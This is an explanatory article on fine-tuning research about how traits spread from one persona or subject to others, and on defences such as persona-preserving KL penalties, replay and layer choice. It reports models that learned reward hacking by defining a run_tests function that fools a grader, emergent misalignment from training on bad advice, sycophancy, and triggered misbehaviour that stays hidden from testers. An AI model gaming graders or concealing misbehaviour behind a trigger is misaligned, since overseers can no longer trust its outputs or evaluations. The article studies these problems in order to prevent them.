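The middle row is a clear case of a small fine-tune that reverts. The model was trained only under the persona prefix, and it almost stopped mentioning goblins when the prefix changed.

The high rates in the last row partly reflect the first round, which had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the first round also made the effect of the second spread to *other* prefixes, where the second round raised the rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. The same round on a fresh model left that rate at 0.4%.

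This can happen even when the two rounds teach unrelated things. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy (here, telling users that a wrong answer is right) from 20.7 to 7.4 points. It also moved the persona prefixes closer to the default. So if the museum first fine-tunes its model on a house style for letters, with no system prompt, and then trains the keeper persona, the keeper's traits may leak more than if it had started with a fresh model.

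In that experiment the distance changed as a side effect, so Zhao and colleagues also changed it deliberately. They trained the model to respond to 8,000 web passages under the Nerdy sentence, which they call Playful Mentor, exactly as it would with no system prompt. Then they taught it the usual behaviours under the same prefix. For comparison, they trained the model to imitate three other characters under Playful Mentor, and an amnesiac under an unrelated prefix, the "echo" of extinct societies.

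| First round of training | Distance of Playful Mentor from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
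| Playful Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default persona reduced narrowness the most for all three behaviours. Narrowness also fell for all three with each of the two other prefixes tested, making nine reductions in nine attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that closeness to the default persona causes a behaviour to spread.

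The size of the effect varies widely between traits, though. When the distance was almost gone, reward hacking spread to every prefix, but the narrowness of goblins fell by only 10.6 points, from 61.9. The bottom row also doesn't fit the theory well. Training an unrelated prefix barely changed the distance, yet the narrowness of sycophancy fell by nine points and that of reward hacking rose by more than seven. Either an extra round of training affects narrowness in ways that distance doesn't capture, or these measurements are noisy. In both cases, there is good reason not to rely on small differences between rows.

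### Persona-preserving regularization

If leakage comes from changes to the default persona, a developer can try to hold that persona still while training another. Zhao and colleagues call their method *persona-preserving regularization*. It adds a KL penalty to the usual loss, but computes the penalty under the default prefix rather than the training prefix:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ln f_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\ \|\ f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

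*f*₀ is the model before fine-tuning, *f*_θ is the model in training, *x* is a user's message and *y* is the answer it should learn. The first term trains the model to give the keeper's answers when the museum's opening lines are present. The second term grows whenever the model, without those lines, answers differently from *f*₀. The second term therefore covers the donor letters, which the museum's original loss left out.

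With the original model first in the divergence, the penalty is largest when the new model makes the original's usual answers unlikely.

A developer can get nearly the same effect with replay, using the original model's answers under the default prefix. The ordinary loss on such answers is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_0}\left[-\ln f_\theta(y)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(f_0 \,\|\, f_\theta) + H(f_0)$$

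The last term is the entropy of the original model's answers. Training can't change it, so minimising the loss on replayed answers minimises the same penalty, estimated from samples. Replay needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a developer can't see the original model's output probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues tested both forms in a hard case by training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prefix from which behaviour normally spreads widely.

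| Model and method | Goblins: training prefix | Goblins: other prefixes | Reward hacking: training prefix | Reward hacking: other prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen, KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama, no penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama, KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |
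| Llama, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Both forms removed most of the leakage, and the behaviour remained at least as common as before under its own prefix. Neither form was clearly better. Llama still cheated about a quarter of the time under other prompts, which would be far too often for a coding assistant.

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, yet it also protected the answers of a noir detective, a merchant and a secretary. The persona hierarchy model predicts this, because all of these characters share the default persona. A simpler possible explanation is that the model just learned to check for the training prefix, because the penalty trained it to behave normally in many conversations without that prefix. Applying the penalty with the detective's prompt instead would help distinguish these explanations. If the default persona is special, this should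 protect the other characters less well. The paper gives results only for the default prefix.

The penalty also made up for a poorly chosen prefix. With the session number as the training prefix, it raised narrowness from 8.2 to 65.4 points, and all four unusual prompts ended up between 56 and 66. This narrowness can also hide bad behaviour from a developer who tests a model without knowing its trigger. With the penalty, the models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time under other prompts, but about 60% of the time or more when their trigger was present.

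### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

The goblins came from reinforcement learning, in which the model can find unwanted answers without anyone writing examples of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader called a function, run_tests, that the model could define in its own answer, so an empty function that raised no error received the same reward as a correct solution.

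The training prefix described the model as an expert programmer. Persona-preserving regularization again applied under the default prefix, with a weight of 0.05, but the new model now came first in the divergence. This order most heavily penalizes answers that the new model gives often and the original gave rarely, such as a newly discovered exploit.

The researchers compared it with the ordinary KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which holds the model close to its original answers on the training task itself. They tested every model under four system prompts, including one that told it not to cheat. The accuracy figures below are averages over these prompts:

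| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| With ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers even when told not to. Both penalties stopped this almost completely, so the ordinary one works just as well against cheating. The difference is in what the model learned otherwise. The ordinary penalty resists every change on programming problems, including the useful ones, and lost most of the gain in accuracy. (Inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the exploit during training, did worse than either, with cheating rates of 23% to 45%.)

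The advantage in accuracy is about four percentage points, or six of the 150 test problems, and each result averages only three training runs. It appeared under all four prompts, but these tested the same trained models, so the four results aren't independent. The comparison also tested the ordinary penalty at only one weight, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the gain. For its own method, the paper reports that a weight of 0.01 was enough to keep cheating below 1% under these prompts, and that larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

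In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty confined a behaviour to its training prefix, but in this reinforcement learning experiment it removed the behaviour under that prefix too. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because supervised examples teach the behaviour directly, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the model has tried it. If the penalty makes the exploit less likely everywhere, the model may never try it often enough to learn it.

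That is ideal for preventing cheating but might be a problem for a persona. The default assistant rarely talks like a lighthouse keeper, so the penalty might also prevent a model from discovering his voice through rewards. With the Nerdy personality, the penalty could have stopped the goblins from spreading, stopped them from appearing at all, or made the personality less nerdy, but nobody has tested which. The museum can avoid this risk by using supervised fine-tuning on its 500 written exchanges.

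### How far these results reach

The experiments used models with four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some related evidence from larger models. It reports that assistants pick up traits from fictional characters they resemble, and that the difference between helpful and other characters also appears in GPT-4.1, though at lower rates. This fits the idea that traits spread more easily between similar personas, but it doesn't test persona distance.

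The behaviours were also much simpler than a character. A program can search an answer for the word "goblin", but a lighthouse keeper has a voice, a history and opinions, and some of these may appear outside the persona while others don't. OpenAI's case suggests this, since the trait that spread beyond the Nerdy personality and drew attention was one small habit.

Every context in the study was a fixed system prompt. In real use, a context can also build up over several turns or come from a document that the user pastes in, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance matters in the same way there. Maiya and colleagues' email test suggests that distance isn't the only factor. Their characters learned their manner without a system prompt, so on this theory it should have spread widely, but it faded in emails. That test changed the task and the format as well as the system prompt, whereas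 Zhao and colleagues kept the questions the same.

The researchers also warn that distance predicts only *relative* narrowness. The museum can use it to judge which of two drafts of its opening lines would probably confine the keeper better, but still has to count his appearances in donor letters to learn whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

Even a persona perfectly confined to its context can spread to other subjects within it. The models trained only on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to general questions on other subjects. With the penalty, those answers appeared only when the trigger was present, but there they were just as common as without the penalty. The penalty restricts a persona by context rather than by subject, so a keeper who should give old-fashioned advice only about lamps could still give it about medicine to any visitor who asks.

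## Keeping a trait to one subject with a KL penalty

Most of what researchers know about how a trait spreads from one subject to others comes from studies of harmful traits. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an instruct model, on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training set to other subjects, where the behaviour is often worse than anything in the training data.

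The effect depends on the model and the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models and found that only two became misaligned consistently across random seeds, and that larger models were more susceptible. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give misaligned answers to 4% of general questions, compared with 20% to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice. Bad advice has therefore become a common test of whether training can confine a trait to one subject.

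### A model that is bad only at medicine

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned an instruct model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also to about 40% of general ones.

The researchers first tried to confine the trait by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. To eliminate general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

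A KL penalty on other subjects worked much better. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, arrived at the same method independently and write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(T) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ P_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

*T* is the set of bad medical answers, *A* is a set of examples on other subjects, *P*₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The loss has the same form as persona-preserving regularization, except that the penalty applies on other subjects instead of under the default system prompt.

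For *A*, Soligo and colleagues gave GPT-4o each medical question with its good and bad answers, and asked it to write a counterpart in another domain, such as finance, with as similar a structure as possible. They computed the penalty on both the good and the bad answers, so even partway through bad financial advice, the model was penalized for predicting the next word differently than it did before training.

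The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A small fine-tune can therefore limit the bad advice to medicine. One version was a single steering vector, and another was a rank-1 LoRA.

If the penalty is too weak, a model can still learn the broad trait at a level too low for an ordinary test to detect. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored 0% on general questions, but they showed general misalignment when the researchers multiplied the learned parameters by a larger factor. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the parameters did not cause general misalignment.

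When Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned. It moved to the behaviour that the same data would have produced without a penalty, rather than back to the assistant, so this is not reversion in the usual sense. The museum would face the same risk if it used a KL penalty to confine its keeper and then fine-tuned on a hundred more exchanges without the penalty.

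### Why the broad trait is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways. The first was *efficiency*, meaning a low training loss from a small change. They measured the size of a change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of the learned numbers. They rescaled each solution to a range of norms and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

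The second was *stability*. They mixed noise into the learned parameters *x*:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

The noise *y* is perpendicular to *x*. If both have the same norm, *x*′ has that norm too, so the formula changes only the solution's direction. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original vector remains. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.

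The ICLR 2026 version of this work adds a measure of how much a solution changes the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data. The general solution changes them more. In the earlier version, the general solution also moved the model about twice as far from the original in KL divergence on questions, even medical ones. Soligo and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave the model a well-developed concept of misalignment, and that a small push in that direction has unusually large effects.

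Together these results explain why ordinary training finds the broad trait. Fine-tuning starts from the unchanged model and takes small steps that reduce the loss, so it is likely to follow a direction that lowers the loss a lot for a small change to the weights. Each batch of examples also pushes the weights slightly differently, and a stable solution is easier to stay in despite this variation.

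It is less obvious why a generally misaligned model should be better at giving bad medical advice. In the online discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to check whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes in this check add heavily to the loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad word a probability of 90% when the check works but 0.1% when it fails, which happens 2% of the time. The general model always gives it 80%. The narrow model has a higher average probability, at 88%, but its average log loss is also higher, at 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 6.91 = 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the general model.

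A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which would make such failures rare. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, and the researcher offered the explanation only as an untested intuition. But the general model has a lower training loss even if failures are very rare, because every training example is medical and a check for medical questions at best leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, in the museum's data, "be old-fashioned" fits exchanges about lamp oil at least as well as "be old-fashioned about lamps".

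If the broad trait comes later than the narrow one, the museum might avoid it by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. With medical data, early stopping avoided a spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain, and none improved broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible if early stopping leaves the model with a slightly worse fit to the training data. For a persona, that would mean a slightly weaker character.

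### What other defences cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version with LoRA on four kinds of bad data. A good defence should keep general answers clean and still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. For the smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the results were as follows:

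| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Distance in feature space | 20.2% | 11.1% | 51.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| Random good examples, 5% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% |
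| Selected good examples, 5% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 52.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Unlike Soligo and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty in this table on the bad medical answers themselves. The penalty therefore opposes the behaviour that the rest of the loss trains, and bad medical advice fell by about a third. The same penalty stopped the model from learning a made-up arithmetic in which the operators swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the penalized model stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, however, the penalty slightly improved accuracy. It seems to do most harm when a task contradicts what the model already does. A lighthouse keeper persona contradicts the assistant in nearly every sentence, so its training answers would probably be the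 wrong place to apply the penalty.

The penalty on distance in feature space compares the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. It made almost no difference at any strength tested, although a stronger penalty might have an effect.

*Preventative steering* adds a persona vector for an unwanted trait, here "evil", to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already pushes the model towards bad answers, so the weights need to change less to produce them. It was the best of these methods at stopping the spread, but it also reduced what the model learned. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the bad medical answers that training was meant to teach fell from 64% to 3%. The loss was worse in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where accuracy dropped to 38%, compared with 91% without steering and 66% before any training.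 The museum would also need to know which trait would leak, and have a vector for that trait alone rather than for the keeper as a whole.

Inoculation prompting used training prompts that described the model as an evil assistant. It only halved the spread here, but worked better in the larger model.

The selected examples came from a general instruction dataset. Kaczér and colleagues scored each example *d* by comparing its loss under an aligned model with its average loss under several deliberately misaligned ones:

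$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \epsilon}$$

A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to write that answer, so training on it opposes the broad trait. The researchers left out refusals, which scored highly but made the model less coherent. Across the four datasets, adding just 5% of such examples cut general misalignment by 94% on average, while the narrow behaviour stayed as common. However, the larger model trained on bad medical data still gave misaligned answers to 7.9% of general questions, down from 35.4%.

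In a related experiment, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) trained a Qwen model on answers that passed on a malicious trait. Raising the KL penalty's weight in steps from 0.5 to 5 cut the rate of misaligned answers from 26% to 4%, but task accuracy fell from 99% to 88%. Penalising only drift in the trait's direction, with some tolerance for small movements, brought the rate to 6% with no loss of accuracy. This again suggests that a penalty does the least harm when it leaves the intended behaviour alone.

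### Adding good examples or penalizing change

Azarbal and colleagues tested seven methods with much less data about how the model should behave elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained the instruct model Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Simply adding these examples to the training data did not prevent broad misalignment. When they were weighted heavily enough to prevent it, the model learned less of the task. The KL penalty on the same examples gave a better tradeoff between preventing misalignment and learning the task. It also beat more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each training step that would affect the good examples.

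The KL penalty's advantage may come partly from who wrote the answers. A commenter pointed out that the penalty and training on good examples should have much the same effect if the original model wrote the answers, as in replay. Azarbal and colleagues replied that their good answers came from an outside dataset, so training on them taught the model that dataset's habits, while the penalty used the same text only to check that the model hadn't changed. They agreed that someone should rerun the comparison with the original model's answers.

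Zhao and colleagues found that replaying the original model's answers was about as good as a KL penalty at confining the goblin trait to one system prompt. But when Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding 5% of the original model's answers to their bad data, these were no better overall at preventing misalignment than the dataset's own answers, though they made the larger model much more coherent. Perhaps 5% is too little for replay to work as well as a KL penalty, or perhaps confining a trait to a subject needs more varied examples than confining it to a prompt.

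Comparisons like this are also easy to get wrong. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

### Does the objective matter for a small dataset?

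A persona fine-tune may use so little text that the choice of loss hardly matters. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on several small instruct models, using the same LoRA settings and harmless data such as school mathematics. The objectives included supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, a KL penalty and ORPO, which adds a term favoring good answers over bad ones to the supervised loss.

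After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to talk into harmful answers, regardless of training objective. Differences between the objectives appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. The researchers also measured whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct endorsed narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics raised its endorsement of these statements at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while the KL penalty and ORPO produced no measurable change at any token count.

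The study counted every token the model trained on, including repeats. The museum's 500 exchanges, at 100 tokens each, come to only 50,000 tokens, but ten passes through them would use 500,000, well inside the range where the objectives differed.

The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After training on mathematics, 11.5% of attacks on the penalized Llama succeeded, averaged over all budgets and attacks. This was the highest rate of any objective, compared with 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the objectives' rates were too close to separate. The personality result is clearer, but it comes from a penalty with a weight of only 0.001 and from training on mathematics rather than on a character. The objectives might diverge much sooner on a dataset that deliberately changes how the model speaks.

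### Training on the model's own outputs

Another way to limit side effects is to choose training answers that require less change to the model. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. *On-policy* training, as in reinforcement learning, uses answers that the model has just produced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science and tool use with both methods. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's other abilities.

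The arithmetic for a single word shows why a model's own outputs move it less. Suppose it gives "oil" a probability of 10% and "electricity" 90%. Each time it trains on "oil", the update pushes the score for that word up by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Each time it trains on "electricity", the score for "oil" goes down by 0.1. If the model picks the words itself, it picks "oil" a tenth of the time, and the average push is

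$$0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$$

Training a model on its own unselected words therefore doesn't change it on average. A reward or filter that favours some answers over others does change it, but can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. But if a human writes the training answers and uses "oil" every time, every update pushes the model toward that word, however unlikely it was before.

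Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task. A simple curve explained 96% of the variance in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the answers were from the model's existing behaviour, and on-policy training is one way to keep that distance small.

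*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger differences. After supervised training on a larger model's answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11 points on a general knowledge test but lost 38 points on average on other tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 15 points and lost nothing on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty wasn't the main reason the model avoided forgetting. Training on correct answers the original model had written in advance still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers before each pass through the data largely prevented it, presumably because answers written at the start stop matching the model as it changes.

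Two later studies dispute how much this depends on who wrote the answers. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones and varied the source of the text separately from the learning rate, the size of each training step. At the lower rate, performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the text made much less difference at both rates.

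In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting. With different settings, ordinary supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate with smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by one point but preserved nine more points of general ability.

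These later results are stronger evidence about the cause, because Piskorz and colleagues changed one factor at a time, and Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting without changing the source of the answers. But Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and their model failed to learn the task fully even with more passes. For a persona, that failure would look like reversion. The keeper would stay out of the donor letters but might not appear reliably for visitors. The museum should therefore try several learning rates and measure how often the keeper appears in both settings.

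All these studies measure lost abilities rather than leaking traits. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on traits in *Conditional misalignment*. They combined supervised training on bad answers with inoculation prompts, and found that misalignment that appeared only with particular prompts tended to be rarer, but did not disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself.

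The museum can apply the same idea without reinforcement learning. The assistant almost never talks like a lighthouse keeper unasked, but it can with a detailed prompt. The staff could have the model write exchanges in character and then correct them. Training on these exchanges should change the model less than training on exchanges written from scratch. It would also avoid importing another model's identity, though the assistant's phrases would probably remain in the keeper's speech.

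### Which prompts the penalty needs

A KL penalty on other subjects preserves the model's behavior only on prompts like those it uses. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users sometimes proposed an answer, which was always correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model then began to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of the assistant correcting users about greatest common divisors prevented this on the original mathematics problems, while similar examples about capital cities did not.

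They saw a similar pattern in a toy task where Gemma learned to name a colour from a point's coordinates and a trigger word. After they retrained it to swap the colours when the trigger word was about positive emotions, it gave wrong answers for every other category. Adding one trigger word from another category to the new training data fixed that word and little else. Adding five words from that category also somewhat improved answers for categories missing from the new data. This test used added examples rather than a penalty, but a penalty also depends on examples, and very narrow ones would probably leave similar gaps.

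Similarity of task may matter even more than similarity of subject. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), when tutoring in other subjects, models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved much more than models trained on misaligned critiques. The museum trains its keeper to answer visitors' questions, so his views on lamps are more likely to spread to his answers about medicine than to the donor letters.

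To confine the old-fashioned advice to lamps, the museum therefore needs prompts beyond the donor letters and parking directions. It also needs visitors' questions about medicine, money and travel, with the usual opening lines above them. The reference for these questions should be the original model given the same opening lines, so that it answers as the keeper. Without those lines in the reference, the penalty would train the model to drop the character whenever a visitor changed the subject.

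The staff don't have to write ideal answers to these questions, because the original model supplies the probabilities to match. But they need to check that they like the original's answers, since the penalty also preserves its faults. For example, if the prompted keeper already recommends mercury for a fever, the penalty will preserve that advice.

Anyone using the penalty also has to decide where the subject ends. A question about trimming a wick belongs in the training exchanges, and one about a child's cough belongs under the penalty, but one about burns from hot lamp oil could go in either. Putting it in both would make the two parts of the loss conflict. If it were in neither, the loss would not directly constrain the model's answer, and Soligo and colleagues' results suggest that the model would learn the broader trait.

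## Where in the network a small fine-tune acts

A KL penalty needs extra prompts and the original model's probabilities on them. It would be simpler to keep the lighthouse keeper persona from spreading by adjusting settings that every fine-tune already has, such as the learning rate or the LoRA rank, or by training only some of the model's layers. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested both ideas in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* The ordinary settings changed how strongly a model learned a trait, but hardly changed how much the trait spread at a given strength. The choice of layers changed the spread at a given strength for only one of the two traits they studied.

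### A straight line across five models

The researchers trained five instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two traits. The first was giving unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In one training example, the model tells a beginner skateboarder to start with the biggest stairs and skip protective gear. The second was sycophancy about legal or medical questions. In one example, the model agrees with a user who believes a company should answer a legal threat by sending over all its confidential information.

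They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models barely changed and others learned the trait thoroughly. With Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied settings such as weight decay, batch size and the number of examples. Another model then judged answers in the training domain and in others, such as cooking and DIY repairs.

Rates can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so a plot of one rate against another tends to bend near the ends. The researchers therefore converted each rate *p* to its *probit*, Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. On this scale, the step from 84% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 50% to 84%. The relationship they found is

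$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

where ID is the training domain and OOD is another domain. The slope β is the amount by which the out-of-domain probit rises when the in-domain probit rises by 1. The intercept α is the out-of-domain probit when the in-domain rate is exactly 50%.

After training on medical questions, all five models fell close to a single line for DIY, and that line explained 97% of the variance. A line explained at least 90% of the variance for each of the ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice, and for each of the four pairs in which the models learned sycophancy from legal questions. One of the five models, Falcon Mamba, has no attention layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on the usual transformer design.

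Lowering the learning rate is a poor way to stop a trait from spreading. It does reduce unsafe DIY advice, but mostly because the model learns the intended medical behaviour less well.

### How well the line predicts a new model

Ideally, a developer could fit the line on older models and use it to predict how a trait will spread in a new one. To test this, the researchers left out each model in turn, fitted the line on the other four, and predicted the missing model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. They scored the predictions with a version of R² that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the missing model's average, and negative for anything worse.

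The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where seven of the 50 tests had negative scores. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both traits. With errors of that size, the museum can anticipate that a trait will spread widely, but it can't distinguish a keeper who appears in 2% of donor letters from one who appears in 10%.

OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The lowest score, −6.81, was for the same model's cooking advice, but the error was only 14 points. OLMo's rates for cooking hardly varied between runs, so it was hard to improve on guessing their average.

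The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, 25.4% were unsafe according to the study's own judge, but only 4.3% were under the stricter rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment. The points still fell roughly along a line under the stricter rubric, and the difference between layers remained. The comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

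### Why weight decay fails where a KL penalty works

In Qwen2.5-14B, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 256, or training all the weights instead, changed the slope by at most 0.13 in any domain. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 also changed it by at most 0.13. Using 6,144 examples instead of 2,048 mostly moved the models along the same line.

Unsurprisingly, *weight decay* has almost no effect in a fine-tune this short. It shrinks every trainable weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the highest decay tested, that fraction is one in a million, so the 128 steps of the standard run would shrink the weights by at most 0.013%.

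Much stronger weight decay would probably not help either, because it doesn't depend on where a behaviour should stop. It shrinks a weight in the same way whether the weight matters for lamp oil, donor letters or both. LoRA rank limits the form of the weight change, but it doesn't restrict the change to particular subjects.

The prompts in a KL penalty on other subjects do contain that information. Training with such a penalty confined bad advice to medicine, and the resulting models had a high in-domain rate and almost no spread, so they would lie far below the line. This doesn't contradict the probit study, because that study used LoRA and weight decay as regularization.

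A developer can also specify what to avoid as a concept instead of a set of prompts. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes one such method, meant for cases where the developer can't correct the spread by changing the data, for instance because the unwanted behaviour never appears in tests.

### Training only the first or the last layers

The researchers next trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest of the model. For the unsafe trait, the slope was generally lower when the trained layers were closer to the output. It was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model, more than twice the largest effect of LoRA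 or weight decay.

From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −1, a value chosen only for illustration. An in-domain rate of 90% has a probit of 1.28. The out-of-domain probit is then −1 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.19 for the first layers and −1 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.53 for the last, which correspond to rates of 42% and 30%. The same calculation for other in-domain rates gives:

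| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, first layers trained | Unsafe DIY advice, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |

With equal intercepts, the shallower line predicts less spread when the in-domain rate is above 50%, but more spread when it is below. A lower slope alone therefore doesn't show that training the last layers helps.

The researchers checked this by pairing runs that had trained different layers but reached nearly the same in-domain rate. The 302 pairs gave 1,450 comparisons in other domains. Overall, training the last layers reduced the spread by a median of only two percentage points. In the 376 comparisons where both models showed the trait at least half the time in-domain, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers led to less spread in 94% of cases. This is good evidence that the method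 works for a well-learned trait, although three-quarters of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B.

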